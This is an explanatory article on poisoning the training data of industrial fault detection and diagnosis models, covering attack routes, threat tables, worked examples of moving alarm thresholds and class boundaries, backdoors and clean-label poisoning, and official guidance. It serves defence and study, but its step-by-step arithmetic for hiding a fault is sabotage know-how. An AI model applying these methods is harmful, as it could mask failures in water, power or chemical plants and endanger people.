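# Poisoning of fault detection and diagnosis models in critical industrial systems

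## Fault diagnosis models and what it means to poison them

Fault detection means deciding whether a machine or process is behaving abnormally, and fault diagnosis means deciding which fault is present and often where. Chemical plants, power grids and water works have long done both with alarm limits and statistics, and they increasingly add machine-learning models trained on their own past records. Security researchers call it poisoning when an attacker deliberately alters this training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. A poisoned model can overlook one particular failure, or misdiagnose it as a different one, while still handling everything else correctly.

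### From a sensor to an alarm

A pump might have a vibration sensor on its bearing housing. The sensor sends its signal to a controller, a small rugged computer that runs the pump and can stop it when vibration passes a fixed limit. The controller reports the value to a supervisory computer, where operators watch the whole site and change settings. The value then goes into the historian, the database that stores the plant's past sensor and control values. Engineers call such equipment operational technology. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

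Months later the same value may become training data. An engineer exports a stretch of history, removes periods that do not belong, and attaches labels if the model needs them. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list historian exports, archived sensor traces, alarm logs, operator annotations and automated preprocessing among the things that go into a training set, and warn that an error or manipulation at any stage can reach the final data. Labels depend heavily on people's notes. If the maintenance log shows a worn bearing on pump 3 between 4 and 9 March, every record from those days gets the label "worn bearing", but without that entry the same records count as normal running.

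After training, the model receives live readings prepared in the same way as the training data, and its output reaches the operator as an alarm or a named fault. A reading can therefore affect both a current alarm and the training of a later model. For rotating machinery, the path from reading to alarm can be short. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes edge devices that preprocess the vibration signal, a secured server that holds the model, and engineers who inspect the machine when the server reports a fault.

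Some recent designs add a language model that reads the diagnostic model's output alongside other evidence and gives the final verdict. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven language models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. On their own, the language models identified the correct state 64.67% of the time, compared with 83.33% for a conventional classifier. Given the classifier's answer, they reached 77.43%, still below the classifier alone. They switched to the classifier's wrong answer in only 15 of the 99 cases where they had initially been right and it was wrong, but they also failed to adopt 140 of the 295 corrections it offered. However, Kim's classifier made ordinary errors, and errors chosen by an attacker could look more plausible.

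### Normal-only detectors and fault classifiers

The oldest automatic fault checks are simple logical rules in the controller. In their paper on *AADMIP*, a demonstration system for testing diagnosis models, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues observe that such rules cannot analyse processes with complex patterns of behaviour. Two kinds of learned model now analyse these processes.

A normal-only detector trains only on data from normal operation and flags whatever departs from it. This suits industry because plants produce normal data constantly and rarely fail. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) recounts that process engineers had an established procedure for this by the early 1990s. They took a reference period of normal running, used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of sensors that explained most of the variation,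 and measured how far each new reading fell from that pattern.

A simple example shows why the combination of readings matters. Suppose a pump normally draws 0.2 amperes for each cubic metre per hour it moves. At a flow of 200, the model predicts 40 amperes. The live reading is 52, which would be normal at a flow of 260 but is 12 too high here. This difference between the reading and the model's reconstruction of it is the reconstruction error. If the detection threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm, is 5, this reading triggers an alarm. An autoencoder does the same with a neural network, which compresses each reading into a few numbers, rebuilds it, and scores the difference. Other detectors trained only on normal data score a reading by its distance from past readings, or by how sparsely past readings fill the region around it.

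The choice of threshold trades missed faults against false alarms. Blakely fixes the false alarm rate at 0.1% of normal readings and then measures how much the detector catches. With one scored reading a minute, that rate allows between one and two false alarms a day.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of each fault and returns a name. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, state the task formally. Let X_t be the sensor values at time t and y_t the label for that moment, either "normal" or one of the fault types. The model f looks at a sliding window of the last k readings, and training searches for the f that minimises the average of

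ℓ(y_t, f(X_{t−k+1}, …, X_t))

over the whole record, where the loss ℓ is small when f gives its highest score to the label on file. In their experiments a window held 32 readings from 52 sensors, or 1,664 numbers, and three different neural networks reached accuracies between 0.89 and 0.91. The formula takes every y_t as true. If the label on file is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer with exactly the same force.

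A classifier can only identify the faults on its list. A detector trained only on normal data can flag a failure nobody has seen before but cannot identify it, so a plant may well use both.

### Counting what a model misses

Suppose engineers test a model on 1,000 windows of data, 100 of which contain a real fault.

| | Model raises an alarm | Model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 90 | 10 |
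| No fault | 30 | 870 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the model catches, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 0.10, and the two always add up to one. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 90 of 120, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 0.82. Accuracy is the share of all windows that the model gets right. Here it is 0.96, which is high mainly because most windows are normal.

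These totals can hide the damage a poisoner wants. Suppose ten of the hundred faults were failing pump bearings, and the model missed only those ten. Overall recall is still 0.90, but recall for pump bearings is zero. Anyone who suspects poisoning therefore needs separate figures for each type of fault.

### Poisoning, evasion, contamination and backdoors

When the bearing in pump 3 begins to fail, vibration climbs from 2 to 7 millimetres per second. An attacker who can write to the archive could add several hundred records of these readings, labelled as normal operation. Each is an anomaly-like poison sample, a training record made to resemble a particular fault but presented as normal or as a different fault. The next model trained on the archive may learn to treat such readings as normal and raise no alarm when a bearing fails. If the attacker instead labelled the records "blocked strainer",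 a classifier might raise the alarm but send the fitter to the wrong part.

An attacker poisons a classifier by falsifying the labels in its training data. A normal-only detector has no labels and treats every record in its training file as normal, so the attacker only has to add an abnormal record to that file.

NIST's official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It dates the first such attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model perform badly on everything, which operators are likely to notice. Targeted poisoning, which includes failure-masking, affects a few chosen cases.

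An evasion attack leaves the training data unchanged. When a bearing fails, the attacker alters the live vibration reading before it reaches the model, so a model that works correctly bases its diagnosis on false data. Its diagnoses are right again once the false readings stop, whereas a poisoned model stays wrong until someone retrains it on clean data.

Contamination is the wider term for wrong or mislabelled records in training data, whether accidental or deliberate. Ozbek and colleagues describe accidental causes such as missing labels, logged event start times that do not match the sensor clock, and carelessly merged exports. An engineer who finds 300 failing-bearing records marked as normal cannot tell from the records alone whether the mislabelling was deliberate, and the errors harm the model either way. Experiments on contamination are therefore also evidence about poisoning, though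 an attacker can choose records that do more harm than random errors would. Researchers express the amount of poisoning as a poisoning budget, the number of altered records as a share of the clean training set. A budget of 10% on 1,000 clean records adds 100, which then make up about 9.1% of the enlarged set.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The attacker must put the trigger into the training data and later into the live readings. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both. The attack using the mislabelled bearing records requires control of only the training data, because the model learns to ignore the failure itself. It is therefore easier to carry out than a backdoor, and also easier to find, because a test on genuine bearing failures exposes it. The same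 test will miss a backdoor unless the trigger happens to be present.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the readings but leaves each record with a label that looks correct, so a reviewer who compares the labels with the maintenance log finds nothing wrong.

### The benchmark datasets

Plants seldom publish their failures, and most experiments use a few public datasets and simulation models. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant from 1993 with 52 recorded variables and, depending on the version, 20 or 28 programmed faults. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a purpose-built water treatment testbed, and its operators recorded data while attacking it. WADI is a similar testbed for water distribution. BATADAL is a simulated water distribution network with staged cyberattacks, made for a contest between detection methods. The IEEE 123-bus feeder is a standard model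 of a 4.16-kilovolt power distribution network with unevenly loaded phases, on which researchers simulate voltage faults.

The three water datasets are therefore about attacks, and the other two are mostly about faults. Blakely warns against treating attacks and faults as interchangeable, because a disturbance that someone designed to stay within a plant's usual range differs from a sticking valve.

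Simulators also overstate how well the models perform. Blakely applied the same designed disturbances to a simulated chemical process and to recordings from an operating sodium facility. On the simulator, with the false-alarm rate limited to 0.1% and at the second of four severity levels, the classical detectors had a 100% detection rate for six of the seven disturbances. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real plant, where neural detectors had the lowest rates. The detectors' rankings on the two systems were positively correlated. A benchmark can therefore help in choosing between detectors, but its detection rates are poor predictors of those at a particular plant.

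### What researchers have tested so far

Most security research on fault diagnosis has studied evasion. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, tested two attack methods on six neural networks that each classified bearing vibrations with more than 99% accuracy. With small changes to the signal, the stronger method caused errors in at least 92% of attempts on average. Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder, and the same method succeeded less than a third of the time on five of the six networks. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, showed that changing a single sensor variable could mislead classifiers on the Tennessee Eastman process about as often as the best method that changes all the variables.

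In a 2024 benchmark, Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested six evasion attacks against five defences on Tennessee Eastman. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the attacks changed each value by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The two defences that worked against the widest range of attacks cut one network's accuracy on unaltered data from 0.90 to about 0.77. Pozdnyakov and colleagues focused on evasion because it needs no insider and acts directly on the model's predictions. The first reason is weaker wherever contractors, remote sites or automatic exports feed the training archive.

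Newer work has made the attacks on live data more realistic. Lee and colleagues reshaped the frequencies in bearing signals without any knowledge of the target model, and reduced accuracy by about 13 to 19 percentage points more than earlier methods did. Blakely designed disturbances to resemble recognisable kinds of interference, such as slow sensor drift or small setpoint changes that an operator might make. None of these experiments altered the training data.

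Direct tests of poisoned fault diagnosis models are few and recent. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that finds voltage faults on the 123-bus feeder. The model's accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unpoisoned model. An engineer could easily attribute that gap to an unlucky training run. They assume that the attacker takes part in training, which is a strong assumption for a utility that trains its own models.

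*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the failure-masking case. Its model predicts the remaining life of simulated jet engines and identifies the fault, and several operators train it together without sharing raw data. A backdoor planted by one dishonest operator hid failures in 94.9% of attempts, with no statistically detectable change in accuracy on clean data. The paper's survey of jointly trained engine models found that nearly all earlier studies assume honest participants, and that the two other 2026 studies that consider an attacker each test one kind of attack against one defence.

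Much of the remaining evidence comes from a related task, detecting cyberattacks from process data. Ozbek and colleagues find that most work there also concerns evasion, and that the earlier poisoning studies looked at detectors that keep retraining while in service. In their own experiment, they put attack records into the normal training data of eleven detectors on SWaT. Such results should carry over reasonably well to normal-only fault detectors, which treat both faults and attacks as departures from normal. They offer little guidance on how poisoning makes a classifier name the wrong fault, because the attack detectors output only "attack" or "normal".

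## Finding out who could alter the training data

A threat model is a written account of who could attack a system, how they could do it and what would happen as a result. Each diagnosis model needs its own, because two models that monitor the same pump may be trained on data handled by different people. The team writing the threat model starts with the failure that would be most harmful to miss, such as a seizing bearing on the only pump that supplies a hospital. The team then traces the training data from the finished model back to the sensors and notes every place where somebody could change a value or a label.

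For each place, the team writes down what access and knowledge an attacker would need, what record the change would leave, and who could check that record. The checker should be someone who could not have made the change. A review of the historian alone covers only the first of the four things that NIST says an attacker might control during training: part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters and the code of the learning software.

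### Six routes into the training data

**Falsified sensor readings.** An attacker can falsify a reading before any computer stores it. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) considers a plant whose sensors are spread over a large area and report to a controller in a guarded building. The attacker cannot get into the network behind the controller, but can swap a sensor, reprogram it, act on it from outside or send false values down its cable or radio link. To keep the false values from raising an alarm, the attacker has to know the sensor's past values. The attack involves no login or file edit, so the historian stores the false value with a correct timestamp, like any other.

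Only a second measurement can expose such a reading, for instance one taken by a technician with a handheld vibration meter. Kravchik and colleagues point out that duplicate sensors protect against faults rather than targeted attacks, since they usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. Employees may not need to break in. Zemskov, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* that sensors are often within reach of staff, and that people with full access to a plant's systems can replace devices or alter their software.

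**Edited historian records.** To change stored values, an attacker needs an account with write permission or control of a computer that has one. The attacker must also know which stored signals feed the model and which dates the next export will cover. Ozbek and colleagues observe that corrupting archives and exports leaves the live process unchanged. Operators therefore see nothing unusual. If the database logs edits, the log shows which account made the change and when, and a backup from before the edit still holds the old values. Someone other than the historian's administrator should check the log and the backup, because an administrator may be able to alter both.

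To corrupt labels taken from maintenance logs, the only access an attacker needs is a login to the maintenance system. They must know when the fault occurred and how engineers turn log entries into labels, but they don't need to understand vibration or flow. Changing or deleting a single entry relabels every record from the days it covers. The maintenance system may keep an edit history. The repair also leaves evidence elsewhere, such as an invoice for the bearing, a timesheet or the old part in a scrap bin, which a storekeeper can check without knowing about machine learning.

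**Outside firms that train the model.** Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, expect vendors to train attack detectors on data from the customer's own process. A dishonest employee of the vendor, or an intruder in its network, then has both the data and the model and needs little other information. Jean and Kuniyilh assume an attacker in about this position for their backdoor in a power-grid model. NIST adds that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training code, particularly when a customer outsources training. The data file may then be clean even though the model has a backdoor.

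The vendor holds the evidence of any change to the training data. The customer can keep a copy of the file it sent, along with its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. These show what the vendor received, but not what it used. The customer can also test the delivered model on fault records that the vendor never had. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine national agencies, encourages operators to push data out of the plant network so that an AI system needs no standing access inside it. This also protects the historian, since a vendor that receives only an export cannot edit it.

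**Bought or shared datasets.** Plants that rarely see failures have good reason to use data from elsewhere. An attacker who controls the seller's or host's copy of a dataset can alter it without any access to the plant. The attacker has to know which faults buyers want to diagnose, and will find it hard to target one site. If the publisher issued a hash, anyone who downloads the file can detect changes made after the hash was computed, but not earlier ones. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) therefore also urges buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate does not cover compromised data that nobody has identified yet.

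**Partner sites that train jointly.** In joint training, each site trains on its own records and sends only parameter updates to a central server. One dishonest partner, or an intruder at one partner, has enough access to poison the shared model. In their engine experiment, Mitra and colleagues hid failures with only this access. The attacker knows the model well, because every partner receives it. The organisation running the server can examine the updates, but only the partner can examine the records behind them.

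### A threat table for one pumping station

A hypothetical station pumps drinking water to a hilltop reservoir. Five utilities jointly train a base model that recognises pump faults. Each spring, a contractor adapts the model to this station using a historian export, labels from the maintenance log and a purchased set of bearing vibration data. The team worries most about a bearing failure on pump 3.

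| Route | Access needed | What the attacker must know | Record the change leaves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor on pump 3 | Key to an unstaffed pump house | Usual vibration and the trip limit | The false values; an entry in the door log | Technician with a handheld meter |
| Historian | One of six accounts with write permission | Signal names and export dates | Edit log; nightly backup | IT security, which has no write permission |
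| Fault labels | Any of 40 maintenance logins | Dates of past bearing failures | Edit history; parts invoices | Storekeeper |
| Contractor | A job at the contractor, or a break-in there | Little more than the job provides | The contractor's own training log | Station engineer, with fault records kept back for testing |
| Purchased vibration data | The seller's master copy | Which faults buyers train on | A changed hash, if the seller published one | Engineer who downloads the file |
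| Joint training | One partner's training computer | The shared model, which all five have | The model update | Utility that runs the central server |

Forty people can change the maintenance log, and none of them would need to know what a failing bearing looks like in the data to falsify it. Nobody at this station compares the log with the invoices. Checking a year of bearing replacements against the stores ledger would take an afternoon, so the team should begin there. Falsifying the sensor's readings requires a physical visit, but no check on the database would reveal it, so the team also needs to schedule measurements with an independent instrument.

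### What holds an attacker back

Readings from a working plant have to agree with one another. Suppose a reservoir has a surface area of 100 square metres, with 200 cubic metres of water an hour flowing in and 150 flowing out. The level must rise by 50/100, or half a metre an hour. If an attacker makes the level look steady, it contradicts the flow meters. Lowering the reported inflow to 150 fixes that but creates a mismatch with the pump current. The pump draws 0.2 amperes per cubic metre an hour, so its meter should now show 30 amperes, but it still shows 40. To hide the change in level, the attacker therefore has to falsify the inflow and the pump current as well.

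Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Erba and colleagues showing that realistic manipulation of an industrial process must satisfy such constraints, which makes it quite different from altering an image. These constraints protect some measurements less than others. Early bearing wear can raise vibration while flow and current barely change, so a false vibration reading conflicts much less with other readings than a false level reading does.

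Controllers make poisoning even harder for an attacker who works through the sensors. In Kravchik and colleagues' scenario, the controller and the detector receive the same false values, and the controller acts on them. If the reported reservoir level drops far enough, the controller starts another pump, which changes the real flow, current and level. These changes may make the poison easier to detect and less effective. With a bearing fault, the controller can block the poisoning more directly. If it stops pump 3 at 7.1 millimetres per second, an attacker who reports 7.5 stops the pump, so the archive does not record it running normally at that vibration.

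Editing the historian's records does not trigger the controller, so the altered data may lack the response that the real station would have made. For example, the archive may show the level falling below the pump's starting point without any pump starting. An engineer who knows the control rules can search for such cases as clues to tampering.

Attackers also need examples of the fault. Plants have few of them, and a vibration recording from another pump, running at a different speed on a different foundation, may not resemble the target pump's failure closely enough to hide it. Ozbek and colleagues used the labelled attacks in SWaT, but state that they do not assume a real attacker would have such a well-curated collection. Their results show what contamination does once it is in the training file, but not how easily someone could assemble it.

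The scarcity of fault records also hurts the defender. If the archive holds 40 genuine records of a failing bearing, an attacker who mislabels 20 has corrupted half of the model's examples of that fault. Mislabelling also avoids the other obstacles, since the readings are real, agree with one another and include the controller's true response. The attacker is limited to faults that the plant has already had, but this is a modest restriction if the aim is to hide a recurrence.

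### The dispute over what an attacker can know

Walita and colleagues object that earlier poisoning research, particularly Kravchik's, assumes too much about what an attacker can do. To teach a detector that a future attack is normal, the attacker must know in advance what the sensors will read during it. Walita and colleagues see two ways to get those readings. The attacker could carry out the attack beforehand, but the still-unpoisoned detector would catch it. The attacker could instead simulate the attack, but that requires a precise model of the plant, and building one is an open research problem even for people with full access to the site.

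Kravchik and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker who knows the sensors' past values and the detector's learning algorithm and settings. They argue that an attacker with knowledge of the model is not unrealistic, because state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial control systems. This is a reasonable argument about the detector, which a spy might copy from a vendor. It does not answer Walita's objection, because an attacker with a complete copy of the detector still would not know how the pressure at the far end of the network will respond when a valve closes.

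Their example of an attack weakens the objection. The attacker reports a very low water level while the tank is full, so that it overflows. The attacker invents that level and doesn't need to predict it, but is still uncertain how the other sensors will read once the controller has reacted. Predicting those readings evidently took real work even with a simulator, since Kravchik and colleagues added two more neural networks as predictors when they took their attack to a simulated plant that responds.

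Walita and colleagues propose a backdoor, which means the attacker doesn't have to make the prediction. Like any backdoor, it also requires access to the live data, which an insider at a vendor might lack.

Both papers are about hiding deliberate attacks, but ordinary faults, such as bearing wear, follow familiar patterns. Somebody with access to the archive can look up the readings from the same pump's last failure, and somebody who edits the maintenance log doesn't need readings. Walita's objection is therefore strongest against an outsider planning a kind of sabotage that the plant has never experienced, and weak against an insider who wants a recurring fault to go unnoticed. A plant should assume that anyone who can read its archive can copy its past faults.

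How much knowledge to assume an attacker has also depends on the purpose. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model and its training, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with gray-box cases in between. It justifies studying white-box attackers mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. An engineer testing a defence should therefore assume a white-box attacker. When deciding which route to close first, it makes more sense to consider what the people with access know.

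### Sabotage of real plants

The incidents that researchers cite are attacks on control systems. Walita and colleagues give one example of an attack by an insider and one of an attack through a supplier. The insider was a man who had worked for the firm that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia. In 2000 he sent radio commands that made pumping stations spill sewage. The supplier example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while operators saw recordings of normal readings. Zemskov and colleagues also cite Triton, malware that exploited two previously unknown flaws to run its own code on Triconex safety controllers.

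None of these attackers poisoned a diagnosis model. Stuxnet's false readings come closest, but they deceived people who were watching at the time, which makes them more like evasion. The cases show that insiders and well-funded groups have obtained the kind of access that several of the six routes require, but we can't estimate from them how often anyone uses it to alter training data. Even a lack of published cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful poisoning would look like an ordinary missed fault unless an investigator examined old training files.

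### Official guidance and law

In the CISA guidance, agencies from seven countries ask operators of critical infrastructure to find out where the plant data used for training is stored, keep it under their organisation's control, and manage who can view or modify it. Operators should also understand how AI vendors use the data, especially through remote, cloud or offshore access. The agencies list both intentional and inadvertent data poisoning among the risks to protect against. Their worked example, a hypothetical generator with a maintenance model, includes a requirement to log any access or change to the collected data. An operator who followed this guidance could fill in most of the access and record columns of a threat table.

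NSA and five other agencies give more detailed advice. They recommend that an organisation cryptographically sign the original dataset and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. Changes should be recorded in a ledger that accepts additions but not deletions, so that no single person can rewrite the history unnoticed. Before each training run, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the run should stop and an audit should begin.

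This advice is sound for historian exports and purchased files, and a plant can follow much of it with ordinary tools. It does not protect against values that were already false when they arrived. A spoofed vibration reading still receives a valid signature, as does a wrong label from an authorised fitter. The signature is still useful because it identifies who to ask about the data.

One piece of NSA's advice could mislead a plant that retrains its model regularly. It says gradual change is more likely to be drift, meaning innocent change in the data, and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. But the attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' work changes the data gradually on purpose, because only readings that raise no alarm enter the next training set, so an operator would see gradual change in either case.

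Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date covers the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

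Many diagnosis models may still fall outside the requirement. An infrastructure system counts as high-risk only if its maker intends it as a safety component, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow. In draft examples, the European Commission includes an AI pressure sensor for drinking water but excludes predictive maintenance, on the grounds that it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can function without it. A model that identifies worn bearings looks much more like predictive maintenance than the pressure sensor.

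The Commission also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of impending outages, partly because a wrong warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed warnings, which are what someone poisoning the model would want. The draft also says that the system is not essential for safe operation. An operator relying on the exclusion should check that this is true at its own site and that other safeguards would catch a fault the model missed.

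## Why samples that resemble faults lead to wrong diagnoses

A model fits false training records as readily as true ones, so an attacker can choose records that change what the model learns. To hide one failure, these records must change the model's output for that failure without changing its other outputs.

### The attacker's problem in one formula

Let D be the clean training set, P the records that the attacker adds, and f_P the model that ordinary training produces from the two together. The attacker looks for the P that gives the smallest value of

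A(f_P) + B(f_P), where f_P minimises the sum of ℓ(y, f(x)) over every record (x, y) in D and P

A is the model's error on real cases of the chosen fault, scored against the answer the attacker wants. B is its error on everything else, scored against the correct answers. For the bearing on pump 3, A is small when the model returns "normal" for a failing bearing, and B is small when the model still recognises a blocked strainer and raises no alarm while the pump is healthy.

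In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula for image classifiers and explain why it is hard to solve directly. P affects the target only through the trained model, so measuring the exact effect of a candidate P requires a full training run. Published attacks therefore rely on approximations.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) adds two conditions for detectors that use reconstruction error. The poisoned records must not raise an alarm, and normal readings must not raise one after training.

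An insider with recordings of an old bearing failure can skip the calculation and file copies of those recordings as normal data. The copies are a crude guess at a good P. Two small examples show why such a guess can work.

### How a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose 1,000 normal readings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. Engineers set the alarm three standard deviations above the mean, at 50 + 3 × 2 = 56. A fault that pushes the reading to 60 triggers the alarm.

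Somebody now adds 50 readings of 60 to the file of normal data. The mean becomes

(1,000 × 50 + 50 × 60) / 1,050 = 50.476

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, was 4. It now has one part from the spread of the genuine readings and another from the gap of 10 between the two groups:

(1,000 × 4) / 1,050 + (1,000 / 1,050) × (50 / 1,050) × 10² = 3.810 + 4.535 = 8.345

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 2.889, so the alarm threshold moves to 50.476 + 3 × 2.889, or about 59.1. With 100 added readings, the same calculation puts the threshold above the fault reading.

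| Readings of 60 added | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 56.0 |
| 50 | 50.48 | 8.34 | 2.89 | 59.1 |
| 100 | 50.91 | 11.90 | 3.45 | 61.3 |

The alarm threshold rises mostly because the standard deviation grows. The mean rises by less than 1, but three standard deviations grow from 6 to more than 10. The threshold passes 60 when the attacker adds the 69th reading.

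A fault that pushes the reading to 65 still triggers the alarm. Healthy running causes even fewer false alarms than before, which an engineer might take for an improvement. The attacker has made both A and B small, and only a test with a fault near 60 would reveal the damage. (A threshold based on the median would have moved much less.)

### How a critical fault gets a minor name

A classifier might assign each case to the fault with the nearer average. If 100 records of a minor fault average 4 on some measure of severity and 100 records of a critical fault average 10, the boundary is halfway, at 7. A case at 7.4 is 3.4 from the minor average and 2.6 from the critical one, so the classifier correctly returns "critical".

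An attacker adds 25 records at 10 with the label "minor". The minor average becomes

(100 × 4 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 650 / 125 = 5.2

and the boundary moves to (5.2 + 10) / 2 = 7.6. The case at 7.4 is now 2.2 from the minor average and still 2.6 from the critical one, so the classifier returns "minor".

The model still correctly diagnoses a typical critical case at 10. No number of such records could change that, because the minor average can approach 10 but never pass it. The errors occur among critical faults that are still mild, the ones maintenance teams most want to catch. A test set of advanced failures would not reveal these errors.

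### The same effect in larger models

**Reconstruction models.** In the earlier pump example, the current at a flow of 200 should be 40 amperes, the faulty reading is 52 and the detection threshold is 5. Suppose first that the model can give only one current for each flow. Training it to minimise squared error makes it predict the average current at that flow. If 10 of every 100 records there show 52 and the rest show 40, the model predicts 41.2. The faulty reading then has an error of 10.8 and still triggers the alarm.

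The attacker would have to move the prediction to 47 to bring the fault's error down to 5. A healthy reading of 40 would then have an error of 7 and cause a false alarm. The two currents are 12 apart, more than twice the threshold, so no single prediction can keep both errors within it. Kravchik and colleagues ran into this limit when a model they had poisoned too heavily began to raise alarms on clean data. A jump in false alarms after retraining is therefore worth investigating, even though most jumps will have innocent causes.

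An autoencoder can avoid this limit. It receives the current as well as the flow, and with spare capacity it can learn to reproduce 40 and 52 equally well. The reconstruction error then drops for the fault and stays the same for normal operation.

Ozbek and colleagues tested a neighbour-based detector that scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record. In the alarm example, the fifth-nearest normal reading to a fault at 60 might be 55, giving a score of 5. Adding five false records at 60, about 0.5% of the file, reduces that score to zero. The alarm based on the mean required 69 false records.

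A flexible neural classifier trained with the usual loss tends to match the mix of labels among similar records. Suppose the archive holds 40 correctly labelled windows from failing bearings, and an attacker adds 60 similar windows labelled "blocked strainer". The classifier that best fits this data gives similar readings a 60% probability of a blocked strainer, so it returns that diagnosis. The attacker could instead relabel 21 of the 40 genuine windows, which would also put the false label in the majority.

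This makes the poisoning budget a poor guide for rare faults. In an archive of 100,000 windows, those 60 records are a budget of 0.06%, but their effect depends more on how many true examples of the fault the archive contains.

### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters readings and leaves the labels correct, depends on how a neural network represents its input. The early layers condense a window of readings into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses them to separate the faults. Two windows that look different to an engineer can have nearly the same features.

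The attacker starts with a genuine record of a blocked strainer and alters its readings slightly. An engineer would still agree that it shows a blocked strainer, but its features now lie close to those of a failing bearing. Training shifts the classifier's boundary to include this record in the strainer region. When a bearing later fails, its unaltered readings produce features inside the enlarged region, and the classifier returns "blocked strainer".

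This attack works best when the features stay fixed. In one set-up, Xu and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final layer, so a poisoned record that started close to its target stayed close. If engineers retrain the whole network, the features change during training and the record may no longer be close to its target. Some attacks still work in that case because the attacker alters records so that they push the network's parameters in the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target would.

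Either way, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the network's design and the training method, and they note that attacks prepared on a substitute model lose much of their effect. The contractor who trains the model has this knowledge, unlike a fitter with a maintenance login.

A detector trained only on normal data has no labels, so the nearest equivalent is Kravchik's first condition, that a poisoned record must not itself raise an alarm.

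### The price of staying unnoticed

Poison samples that resemble a fault must be close enough to it to change how the model classifies it. But the more the fault differs from normal operation, the more these samples stand out in normal data. The alarm example shows what happens when an attacker makes them less conspicuous.

| Value of each added reading | Standard deviations above the normal mean | Records needed to hide a fault at 60 | Share of the enlarged file |
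|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 | 232 | 18.8% |
| 60 | 5 | 69 | 6.5% |
| 70 | 10 | 17 | 1.7% |

If a filter removes every record above the original alarm limit of 56, the attacker needs more than three times as many records as with copies of the fault. These records also form a large cluster at the limit, which a simple histogram would reveal.

The last row shows that records can harm a model without resembling the fault. A model that depends on an overall mean and standard deviation reacts most strongly to extreme values, so each reading of 70 moves its alarm further than a reading of 60 does. But seventeen readings of 70 do not change the neighbour-based detector's score for a fault at 60, because normal readings near 55 are still closer to 60. Resemblance matters most in models whose output for each reading depends on the training records near it, including flexible neural networks.

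The experiment by Ozbek and colleagues on the SWaT water treatment data is the best industrial test of this trade-off. They chose the attack records for the normal training file either at random from all those available or by taking the ones closest to the average normal state, which should be the hardest to notice.

At a budget of 1%, the random draw cut the F1 of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to 0.335, and that of an autoencoder that reconstructs sequences of 30 readings from 0.881 to 0.440. The F1 of an autoencoder that reconstructs one reading at a time fell more gradually, from 0.867 to about 0.566 at a budget of 10%. At small budgets, the inconspicuous records often did less harm than the random draw. The neighbour-based detectors withstood them up to higher budgets but failed badly at 10%.

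That late failure happened partly because there were too few attack records to choose from. For the detectors that score single readings, a 10% budget is about 27,700 records, and the training data contained only about 38,200 attack records. Choosing the closest 27,700 therefore meant taking 72% of them and leaving out only the farthest 28%.

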